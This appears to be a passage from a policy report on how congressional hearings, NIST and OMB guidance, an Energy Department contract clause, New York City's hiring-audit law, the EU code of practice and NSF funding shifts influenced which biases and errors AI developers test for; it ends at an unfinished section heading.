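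The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had tested a different task, matching a face to a database. Its lawyer Neema Singh Guliani said the group had used Amazon's product to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots. The product falsely matched 28 members, 40 percent of whom were people of colour. Three of the 28 sat on the committee, and one of them, William Lacy Clay, asked Guliani for more detail about the test, which had cost about $12. She urged the committee to find out how accurate companies' products were and said the FBI had not fully tested its own systems.

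Members of both parties wanted limits on face recognition, but testing and improving its accuracy would have addressed only some of their concerns. Clare Garvie of Georgetown University told the committee that New York police had searched for a beer theft suspect using a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, a method that no improvement to the algorithm would make sound. Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, worried about the FBI searching driver's licence photographs without the approval of any elected official, and recalled that the tax authorities had targeted people for their political beliefs. A more accurate system would make such surveillance easier.

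At the House Oversight Committee's first hearing, the chairman, Elijah Cummings, said that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had been asking the FBI since 2016 to change its face recognition database, partly to ensure accuracy. At the second, on 4 June, a GAO director testified that the FBI still hadn't responded adequately to five recommendations, according to the committee's *Oversight Committee Held Bipartisan Hearing on Federal Agencies’ Use of Facial Recognition* (2019). At the third, on private companies, the new chair, Carolyn Maloney, called the technology "just not ready for primetime", a complaint about unreliability even though she was introducing a hearing on civil rights. Companies had known about the unequal error rates since the first audit appeared in 2018, so any repairs they made after these hearings may not have been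 a response to Congress.

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, led to a different kind of request, aimed mainly at social media companies. At the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019) hearing on 13 June, the chairman warned that fakes could disrupt the 2020 election. He also expected troll farms to use text-generating software to write false news stories at scale. He wanted social media companies to adopt protective policies before the election. His chief example was a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, made without AI.

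Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that researchers could have been tracking the progress of synthetic media with quantitative metrics for years, and that government should do so by studying the scientific literature. These metrics would have measured how good the fakes were becoming, not how often any company's product failed. David Doermann, who had run the US military's research programme on detecting manipulated media, said that some detectors were reliable for the moment, but only because deepfake makers had not yet tried to hide the technical traces. A detector's score from 2019 might therefore be a poor guide to its performance a year later.

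### The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings

After ChatGPT appeared, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses all 15 hours of testimony. Of the 21 witnesses in its table, eight, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, were affiliated only with technology companies. Five more had other current or past ties to the industry, three represented news and media organisations, one was a state official, and four were academics. None represented a civil rights organisation, whereas the ACLU, Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and a former president of an association of Black police executives had all appeared at the first face recognition hearing.

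Leach identifies three accounts of AI that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up. One is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company's tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change but couldn't yet do so. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, later listed the same goals among AI's productive uses without that qualification. Another is that AI is inevitable. An executive of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said that the pause in development some experts had called for wasn't going to happen.

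In the third account, which Leach calls AI nationalism, American companies build AI that carries American values, and heavy regulation would help China. Witnesses used this account to argue for light rules. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted "precision regulation" of particular uses rather than of the technology. Under such rules, an employer might have to test its hiring software, while the developer of the underlying model might not have to test anything.

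Leach argues that these accounts obscured present harms, including discrimination, faulty output and environmental damage. Leach also objects to the word "hallucination" because it makes false answers sound like flukes, when this kind of technology is bound to produce them.

The analysis relies on representative quotations and doesn't count how often each account came up, so it can't show how much of the 15 hours went to present harms. Some of it did, since one hearing was about journalism and another, in 2024, was about election deepfakes. New Hampshire's secretary of state testified at the deepfakes hearing, alongside the heads of three companies that generate or detect synthetic media. No hearing was devoted to discrimination or unreliability in the way that this one was devoted to misinformation.

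*AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), an essay from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, criticises the same senators from the opposite political side, as too eager to regulate. It describes the first of the six hearings, on 16 May 2023, as part of a debate driven by fear. Senators and witnesses discussed a new federal agency, licences and compulsory audits. These proposals don't contradict Leach's findings, since Altman himself was asking for regulation at the time, and a senator can believe that AI will cure cancer and still want it licensed. Licences and audits would have required tests of some kind, but a call for an audit doesn't specify whether the auditor should look for bias, falsehoods or something else.

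### Competition, censorship and children

An R Street Institute essay contrasts the 2023 hearing with the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on 8 May 2025, titled "Winning the AI Race". The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted to remove restraints on the AI industry, and he and many colleagues named beating China as a priority. Altman now said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The essay attributes part of his shift to the new administration, which had repealed President Biden's executive order on AI. Concern about geopolitical competition was already growing between 2017 and 2019, when Schiff found that the share of congressional AI tweets mentioning it rose from almost nothing to about a quarter.

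A lawmaker who wants to win a race has less reason to ask about error rates, though other senators continued to raise particular faults. In September 2025, parents told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides or self-harm. On 29 October, at a Senate Commerce hearing on alleged censorship by technology companies, Senator Blackburn raised Gemma's false accusations against conservatives. Her letter to Google the next day did not ask how often the model did this or whether the rate differed by party. Even before the hearing, the White House had told agencies to demand political neutrality from the language models they buy.

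The difference from 2019 may have more to do with what outsiders gave lawmakers than with the lawmakers themselves. Buolamwini and the ACLU brought numbers that members could ask about. Blackburn had two examples but no error rate.

In the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties talked about job losses, utility bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale. The firm expects AI to be at the top of the agenda when the new Congress meets in January 2027, with hearings and subpoenas. Of the three campaign issues, only how chatbots respond to children is something a developer could test for and fix in the model itself.

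## What government rules tell developers to measure

In January 2023, the US government's general guide to AI risk described fairness in terms of equality, equity and discrimination. By December 2025, the White House was telling federal agencies to require political neutrality in their contracts for language models. Both documents also call for accuracy, but neither requires developers to run a particular test. Officials can name a concern, request documents about it or require a test, but most of the federal texts do not require one.

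### NIST's framework and its companion

Congress ordered NIST to write a voluntary guide to AI risk in a 2020 law. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. It treats validity and reliability as the base for the others. NIST published the guide two months after ChatGPT appeared, so most of the drafting came before chatbots were a mass product. Federal guidance already centred on reliability by then, which fits Schiff's finding that reliability entered policy more easily than fairness.

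NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable. It also asks them to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. NIST sets no metric or pass mark for any of this. A company that sells speech recognition could compare its error rates for men and women, or for people with different accents, and either comparison would count as an evaluation of bias.

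NIST had reasons to leave this open. Experts did not agree on how to measure most AI risks, and the acceptable level of risk depends on the use. NIST also warned that metrics can be oversimplified or gamed, and can reflect factors unrelated to the harm. These reasons are fair, but leaving this open also allows a developer to do very little.

In a 2023 executive order, President Biden told NIST to write a companion to its AI risk framework for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The resulting profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists 12 risks. One is "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated falsehoods, which it calls a natural result of how the models work, since they predict likely words. Another is "harmful bias or homogenization", which includes stereotypes and worse performance for some groups or languages. A third, "information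 integrity", covers misinformation and deliberate disinformation.

The invented conviction of Dana Reyes would count as confabulation. It would also count as an information integrity problem if it spread, and as harmful bias if the model invented more crimes for people with Hispanic surnames. But none of the 12 definitions mentions unequal treatment of political views, so none covers the complaint from Reyes's party.

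NIST suggests actions for each risk, and those for bias are unusually specific. It names BBQ, the stereotype benchmark, and Winogender, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in a pronoun's gender. It also suggests red-teaming, field tests with members of different groups, and formulas such as demographic parity, under which each group should receive a favourable outcome at the same rate. Researchers had published both benchmarks well before 2024, Winogender in 2018. NIST was endorsing existing tests, so a developer that reports a BBQ score isn't necessarily responding to the government.

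For information integrity, many of the suggested actions concern provenance, meaning records or watermarks that show where content came from. This is probably because NIST's public working group limited itself to governance, provenance, testing before release and incident disclosure. A watermark may help a reader recognise a fake image, but it doesn't measure how often a chatbot gets an election date wrong.

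### New instructions in 2025

The AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up under Biden, worked with a consortium of companies, universities and other outside partners, whose members signed a cooperative research agreement. In March 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had sent them a new version. In it, NIST told partners to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness" (Smith, 2025), and dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. In the earlier agreement, NIST had encouraged researchers to find and fix bias related to gender, race, age or wealth. According to the trade magazine B&T, the new version also dropped a mention of tools to identify misinformation.

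Biometric Update, a news site about identification technology, made a stronger claim, that NIST instructed scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Smith and B&T both describe a smaller change, a shorter list of expected skills. NIST did not forbid anyone to test for demographic bias in either version, but the agreement shows what it wanted its partners to work on. A month later, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive on ideological bias had also begun to reach government scientists.

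In June 2025 the Commerce Department also renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By July the White House was calling the group of outside partners the NIST AI Consortium, without the word "safety".

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion ...". The instruction fits the framework badly. As CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, pointed out, the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. The framework's generative AI profile does, but the plan doesn't name that profile. Diversity, equity and inclusion appear in a passage about who should take part in managing AI risk, and another passage asks organisations to assess the environmental impact of training models. NIST could delete both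 passages and still ask developers to evaluate fairness and bias, because the framework makes that request elsewhere. However, officials following the instruction may remove more than it requires.

NIST has been slow to publish the revised version. In August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan, a notice on NIST's website cited the plan and described the revision as still in progress. The 2023 text, including its request to evaluate bias, remains available. In other work, NIST released an outline for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure in April 2026, and in July it launched a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

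Another instruction in the plan led to a test much faster. CSET notes that the White House directed NIST to evaluate Chinese models for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. About ten weeks later, at the end of September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that included a measure of how often they repeated the party's narratives. Political attention clearly led to this test of political slant, but the government ran it on a foreign competitor's product, and no developer had to change anything.

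In February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation with AI, according to Fortune (2025). In its announcement, the government described the excluded topics as "bias or freedom of speech" and listed weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. Axios (2025) connected the new name with job cuts at the American institute and with Vice President JD Vance's remark in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Developers could still test for bias, but they had less reason to expect a government institute to check for it.

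### What federal agencies must request

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out. The order sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means the model should be a nonpartisan tool. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

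Despite its title, then, the order covers factual error as well as political slant.

The neutrality principle is hard to test because part of it depends on the developer's intention. If a model writes more warmly about one party than the other, a tester who sees only its answers can't tell whether the developer trained it to do so or whether it picked up the slant from its training text without anyone at the company noticing.

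*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into purchasing rules. Russell Vought issued the memorandum, usually known as M-26-04, as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending. Agencies must include contract terms on the two principles in any request for bids or order for a language model issued after 11 December 2025. They should also amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable" before exercising any option to extend them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and create a process for staff to report answers that violate the principles. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. It does not apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow it there where they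 can.

At a minimum, an agency must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the model
- a model, system or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials or guides
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback about answers that violate the principles

Only the card is likely to contain test results, and Vought says just that such cards often include benchmark scores, without specifying which ones. A vendor could apparently meet the minimum with a card that includes nothing on political slant or any other bias.

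An agency may ask for more if it thinks its planned use calls for it. It can ask what the developer did in training to make answers more factual, what standing instructions the model receives, what its filters block, and whether the developer modified the model to comply with regulations from any government other than the US federal one, which would include US states and foreign countries. It can also request the methods and results of the vendor's bias evaluations. Vought's only example is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". A prompt pair is two requests that differ only in the political side they take. A tester might ask for one essay in favour of stricter gun laws and another against them, then compare their quality. The memorandum also suggests benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions.

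In 2024, the bias benchmarks NIST named covered stereotypes, gender and hateful content. Seventeen months later, OMB also used the word "bias", but its example of a test for it was political. Vought's guidance does not define the word, so an agency that wanted BBQ scores could still ask for them.

Developers had published tests of political slant before M-26-04 appeared, so the memorandum cannot have prompted those tests, although the July order could have. OMB may even have taken the idea of prompt pairs from developers, in which case the companies influenced the rule at least as much as it influenced them.

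### The Energy Department's stricter version

Agencies can ask for more than OMB's minimum, and the Energy Department did. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (8 May 2026), a letter to the department's purchasing officers, includes a clause for them to put into contracts. The clause requires the contractor to evaluate its system for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", using prompt pairs and ambiguous questions where feasible. The contractor must also give the department a summary of the results on request and verify each year that the system still complies. If the department finds a material case of systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at no extra cost.

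A contract clause that carries out an order against "woke AI" therefore covers demographic bias again, although Vought's memorandum never mentions it by name. The letter also defines algorithmic bias as systematic prejudice or unfairness and refers to the government's duty to serve all citizens equitably. It doesn't explain why this language was included. The purchasing staff may have reused it from older policies, or they may have thought that equal treatment was part of a working product.

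The clause also goes further than OMB on factual error. The contractor must warrant that it used reasonable processes to keep answers factual, including evaluation on appropriate benchmarks and safeguards against fabricated content. If the government reports repeated inaccuracies, the contractor must take reasonable corrective measures. Before asking for bids, department staff should set minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance. They must also require testing for bias and a plan to mitigate it, but the letter sets no threshold for bias.

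This is a requirement to test, with payment and even the contract at stake. It applies only where AI is a predominant function of what the department is buying, and it excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run the national laboratories. The department said the policy was difficult to apply to research and promised further guidance. The wording on who writes the tests is also muddled. It calls for "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which a contractor could reasonably read as permission to propose its own.

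### Should vendors test themselves?

The strongest criticism of OMB's approach is that vendors produce the evidence about their own products. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) argues that companies can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks while it still fails in use. Merve Hickok is part of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for stricter rules on government AI. An OMB memorandum from April 2025 requires independent evaluation when agencies buy AI systems, but M-26-04 doesn't repeat that requirement for language models. Hickok interviewed more than 20 public purchasing professionals, and all of them wanted independent evaluations.

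The cards that agencies receive also differ widely. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, released Grok 4 without a system card. In a later card, xAI acknowledged political bias but, according to Hickok, gave no meaningful detail on what it had done about it. The card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". Hickok's organisation had already asked OMB to act against Grok, so it is not a neutral observer, but anyone can check the published cards.

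Hickok also objects to the lenient treatment of existing contracts, since most of the large developers already had one. xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 at 42 cents per agency, and OpenAI's contract, at one dollar, ran until August 2026. At those prices, withholding payment is a weak threat. A developer that charges a dollar presumably wants something else, such as a large group of government users, and would care more about losing access to them.

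There is a reasonable case for light requirements. Agencies often buy through resellers, who know less about a model than its developer does. Vought tells agencies to take this into account and advises them to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights. One set of tests would not suit every purchase. Vought notes that truthfulness is probably more relevant than neutrality for software that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Extra paperwork also takes time and money, which Hickok acknowledges but considers less important than people's rights and safety.

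An independent tester would reduce the conflict of interest, but someone would still have to decide which questions are fairly paired. If the government decided, each administration could define neutrality to suit itself, and developers might apply that definition to the models everyone else uses. If vendors decide, they can choose questions on which their models do well. OMB has mostly left the choice to vendors, which protects them from a politically motivated test but makes their results hard to compare.

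### New York City fixes a metric

New York City took the opposite approach in Local Law 144, a 2021 law on hiring software that it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The city's rules specify what the auditor must calculate.

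The main figure is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, it is the selection rate of a group divided by the selection rate of the group that does best:

impact ratio = (selection rate of the group) ÷ (highest selection rate of any group)

If a tool advances 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the selection rates are 30 percent and 50 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample instead of the selection rate. The calculation covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of them, such as Black women, but not age or disability.

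The city sets no pass mark. But since 1978, US federal employment guidelines have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, so an employer that published a 0.6 would give potential plaintiffs a useful number. The political decision to require publication therefore adds to employers' existing legal risk.

A fixed metric makes results comparable, but it also determines what the audit misses. An employer could raise the ratio in the example from 0.6 to 1 by advancing only 30 of the men, without advancing any more women. A tool that picked applications at random would also score close to 1 in a large sample, though it would be useless for finding good staff. The law requires a test for demographic bias but not for reliability.

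*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (less than 5 percent) and the required notices from 13. These figures don't give the compliance rate, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be breaking it, and an outsider can't tell which.

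Weak enforcement has made this worse. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. A precise metric has little effect if employers can decide they are exempt and nobody checks.

### Discrimination in the European code

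The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful ones. These developers must evaluate their models and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can show they comply, so the code's list of risks largely determines which tests signatories must run.

Independent experts wrote the code and published drafts for comment. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, along with cyber-attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, and persuasion and manipulation. The third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. The final text, from July 2025, specifies four risks that every signatory with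 such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and false content appear only as examples of other systemic risks a company might find.

A signatory must therefore consider discrimination, but it may skip the detailed evaluation if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. One argument for the change is that discrimination often depends on how people use a model, and the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, including a duty to examine training data for bias. Civil society groups still objected to the demotion. A stereotype in one general-purpose model can carry over into thousands of products, and the companies that build those products may be unable to find or fix it.

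### How the texts compare

The table includes only texts that bear directly on developers or on organisations that use their products. "Factual error" includes broader requirements for accuracy.

| Text | Demographic bias | Political slant | Misinformation | Factual error | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Evaluate, by any method | No separate entry | Not named | Show that the system is valid and reliable | Voluntary guidance |
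| NIST generative AI profile, 2024 | Existing benchmarks suggested | Not among the 12 risks | Under information integrity | Under confabulation | Voluntary guidance |
| M-26-04, 2025 | Not named | Prompt pairs, if the agency asks | Not named | Accuracy scores, if the agency asks | Agencies must request documents |
| Energy Department clause, 2026 | Test | Test | Not named | Evaluate on benchmarks | Contractor must test |
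| New York City law, 2021 | Impact ratio | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Employer must obtain an independent audit |
| EU code, final text, 2025 | Example of a further risk | Not named | False content is an example of a further risk | Not among the four specified risks | Signatories must assess the four specified risks |

In the United States, the change from demographic bias to political slant came soon after a change of president, and the White House openly asked for it. Customer demand and technical progress are unlikely to have been the main cause. But discrimination lost its place in the EU code during the same months, and the European drafters were not following an American order against "woke AI". Britain's government also dropped bias from its institute's focus in early 2025, citing security. In Europe, growing interest in weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control may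 have displaced discrimination without a dispute over political slant.

Factual accuracy stayed in the federal texts under both presidents. Neither party objects to it, and agencies want software that works under any administration. If developers expand their tests of factual error after 2025, the truth-seeking principle will not explain the change well on its own, because NIST had already asked for evidence of reliability in 2023 and paying customers had their own reasons to want it. A rise in tests that use political prompt pairs would be easier to connect with the new rules, at least among companies that sell to the government.

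## Where research money went

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most scientific fields, set up a programme on fair AI in 2019, probably in response to public controversy over biased software. In 2025 it cancelled hundreds of grants on subjects such as diversity and misinformation because they did not fit a new administration's priorities. It is harder to show that these decisions changed what AI companies test, because NSF mostly funds universities, while companies themselves run most of the tests in their system cards.

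### Fairness research with Amazon

NSF ran the fairness programme with Amazon, whose face recognition software critics were attacking at the time. The first full proposals were due in June 2019. NSF and Amazon each planned to provide about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). Amazon took no part in choosing the projects, according to Amazon Science, the company's research site.

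At least one grantee, Carnegie Mellon University professor Jason Hong, linked the work to public worry. He cited "increasing concerns over biases in AI systems", such as computer vision that worked worse for Black people (Spice, 2021, *CMU Researchers Win NSF-Amazon Fairness in AI Awards*). But an NSF official told Nextgov that the agency had been funding fairness research "for some time", so public concern may have enlarged an existing effort rather than started one.

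The last call closed on 3 August 2021 and offered $600,000 to $1 million per project. NSF picked thirteen projects in 2022, worth up to $9.5 million according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. The programme therefore reached the end of its planned three years under President Biden, before the political turn against fairness, so that turn can't explain why the money stopped after 2022.

NSF's award records also understate the programme's funding. They include only the agency's own share, not Amazon's, as NSF warns in its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*.

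### Misinformation and safety

Indicator, a publication about online deception, searched NSF's records for grants that used the words "misinformation" or "disinformation". It found 50 from 2005 to 2014 and 419 from 2015 to 2024. NSF awarded 174 of them during Trump's first term and 207 during Biden's. Awards peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic. Until 2025, the president's party seems to have mattered less than events such as the pandemic. Some of the growth may reflect a change in vocabulary, since applicants adopt fashionable terms.

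The largest single programme on the subject was probably a 2021 track on trust and authenticity in communication. The Federalist (2025), a conservative magazine that calls the resulting tools censorship, cites House Judiciary Committee figures showing that twelve teams took part in the first phase, six of them later received $5 million each, and funding totalled $39 million. The projects dealt with what people read and share online, and tools that help people respond to false rumours don't measure how often chatbots invent them.

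NSF announced its programme on safe AI, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), on 27 February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared. NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two linked philanthropic funders. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million and listed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The three partners would probably have needed more than three months to agree on the programme, so a donor's long-standing interest explains it better than news about chatbots does.

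| Programme | Dates | Amount | What the amount covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness in AI | Awards from 2020 to 2022 | About $20 million | The original plan, half of it from Amazon |
| Trust and authenticity track | Began in 2021 | $39 million | All awards, by the House committee's count |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Calls closed in 2023 and 2024 | $10.9 million | Eleven projects that NSF announced together |

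These amounts can't be used to rank the government's priorities, because one is a planned figure, another is a total, and the third may leave out later awards. NSF also funded all three subjects through its ordinary programmes. Foundation spending is even harder to compare, because nobody seems to have published totals for demographic bias, misinformation and reliability that use the same definitions and years.

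### The 2025 terminations

On 18 April 2025, NSF (2025) published new priorities and began cancelling grants that didn't match them, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion, environmental justice, and misinformation. It said it would not support research to combat misinformation if the research could be used to infringe Americans' free speech in favour of a "preferred narrative". Researchers could not appeal the cancellations to the agency.

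Projects whose impact is limited to groups defined by traits such as race or sex no longer fit NSF's priorities, but NSF did not ban research on demographic bias in AI. Researchers may still study such groups when this is "intrinsic to the research question" and fills an important gap in knowledge. A study of why face recognition fails on darker-skinned women might qualify. Applicants who weren't sure whether their project qualified could easily propose something else.

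The first wave of NSF cancellations covered about 430 grants worth $328 million, including work on detecting deepfakes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). By late May, NSF had listed more than 1,700 cancelled grants, according to *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) from AERA, an association of education researchers. Nearly 200 of these were Harvard grants, cancelled as a group regardless of subject.

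Computing grants were a small part of the NSF cancellations. Grant Witness, a volunteer project that tracks cancelled grants, counted 1,043 in an early tally, *NSF Summary*. NSF's computing directorate had made 85 of them, which accounted for about 7 percent of the money, while science education accounted for more than half. These shares are based on the full value of each award, including what researchers had already spent. The social science directorate, which funds some research on misinformation, lost another 266 grants.

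To estimate how much money misinformation research had lost, Indicator identified 136 grants at risk, worth $93.9 million, and wrote to every lead researcher, 28 of whom replied. From the replies and public posts, it confirmed 25 terminations, worth $24.5 million, of which about $7.5 million was probably unspent. It then multiplied the unspent amount by about four to allow for the researchers who hadn't replied, and put the field's loss at roughly $30 million. That may be too high, because people who had just lost a grant had more reason to reply.

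The records have become harder to use since then. Ross (2026) notes in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* that the agency had not updated its public list since June 2025. In April 2026, NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, alleging inadequate disclosure of foreign funding. Suspensions don't appear in public records. Scott (2026) reported in *NSF grant data update* that in June, Grant Witness put the unspent value of NSF grants still terminated at $762 million. NSF has also been making fewer awards across the agency, according to AAU, an association of research universities. A drop in new fairness grants in 2026 would therefore not by itself show that officials had singled out the subject.

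### What the courts restored

On 23 June 2025, a federal judge in California ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. NSF reinstated 114 awards within a week. The order protected researchers who had received a form letter with no reason specific to their grant, and those who had lost grants because of the president's orders against DEI.

In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit treated the two groups differently. On 26 May it upheld protection for the DEI group, finding that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants to suppress a viewpoint. It reversed protection for the form-letter group because theirs was essentially a contract claim, which the district court probably had no power to hear. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to take the case, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case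 on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026).

The appeals court's free-speech reasoning concerned DEI and environmental justice and didn't mention misinformation, so the description of a grant could decide whether its holder got the money back. A University of California researcher who lost a grant to study racial bias in chatbots may have a better claim than a colleague who lost one to study chatbots' false election claims, even if both received the same letter. The colleague could still argue that NSF had punished a viewpoint, since the agency gave speech as its reason for ending such work, but would need a court to extend the ruling.

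Researchers elsewhere have had less help from the courts. In September 2025 a judge in Washington refused early relief to academic groups challenging the termination of about 1,600 grants worth more than $1 billion, as Bloomberg Law's *Academic Groups Denied Early Relief Over Science Agency Grants* (2025) reported. In March 2026 the same judge allowed part of the case to continue. In July a Massachusetts judge ruled that the administration could not use a policy change to rewrite the terms of existing grants and then cancel them, according to Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*.

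### Titles and keywords

Several of the eleven projects NSF described under the title "Safe Learning-Enabled Systems" involve testing self-driving cars, robots and power grids. A Harvard project seeks mathematical guarantees about the behaviour of systems like ChatGPT. Another project, at two universities in California and Illinois, aims to prevent bias and discrimination as well as unexpected failures. None of NSF's summaries mentions measuring how often a chatbot gets facts wrong.

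The fairness programme has the same problem. One aim of its 2022 projects was to make speech recognition more accessible. Software that can't understand some speakers is both unfair to them and defective.

Keywords can mislead even more than titles. One cancelled grant Indicator found was for teaching materials about AI and merely mentioned "misinformation" in its abstract. Another was for using AI to detect false or biased health information that disproportionately harms minority groups, so it could count under either heading. NSF said it had no list of words to avoid.

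Researchers also change their wording under pressure. In March 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, told staff to remove "DEI language" from awards that didn't support DEI activities. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) examines how the research could then continue under a different description. In December, NIH introduced software that reportedly checks applications against at least 235 terms. If AI researchers respond the same way, keyword searches will overstate how fast fairness research is disappearing. The developer who told Reuel and colleagues that the company "downplays" its work on bias described a similar practice.

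### Who pays for the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards for leading models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, developers ran 68 percent (about 353) internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' system cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

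A small group of foundations, companies and governments provided most of the visible outside funding. Because even random allocation would be uneven, the researchers compared this concentration with what chance alone would produce. If 20 grants were spread at random among ten funders, a few funders would probably make three or more and one might make none. The actual funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The comparison doesn't show the cause, which could be shared priorities or simply a shortage of interested donors.

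The comparison covers only disclosed funding. If many small donors go unnamed, funding is less concentrated than it appears, and the outside tests may be less independent than they seem because developers could be paying evaluators without saying so. Some evaluators reduce this uncertainty. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models, promises to disclose any industry sponsorship of its research. The 68 percent is also a share of cited evaluations, so a quick question set counts as much as a month of expert testing, and it doesn't separate tests of bias from other tests.

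Developers also influence outside tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes arrangements in which the developer sets the terms, sometimes restricting what evaluators may report and giving them very short deadlines. A politician who wants an outside test of a new model may therefore have more success pressing the developer than funding a university.

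Philanthropy offers some independence from companies, but a proposal in Tech Policy Press describes it as "unpredictable and insufficient" and calls for developers to pay into a common fund instead. For example, Redwood Research, a non-profit that tests safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The fall may be less severe than it looks, since a charity can record a multi-year grant all at once, and Redwood kept operating on its reserves.

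### From grant to test

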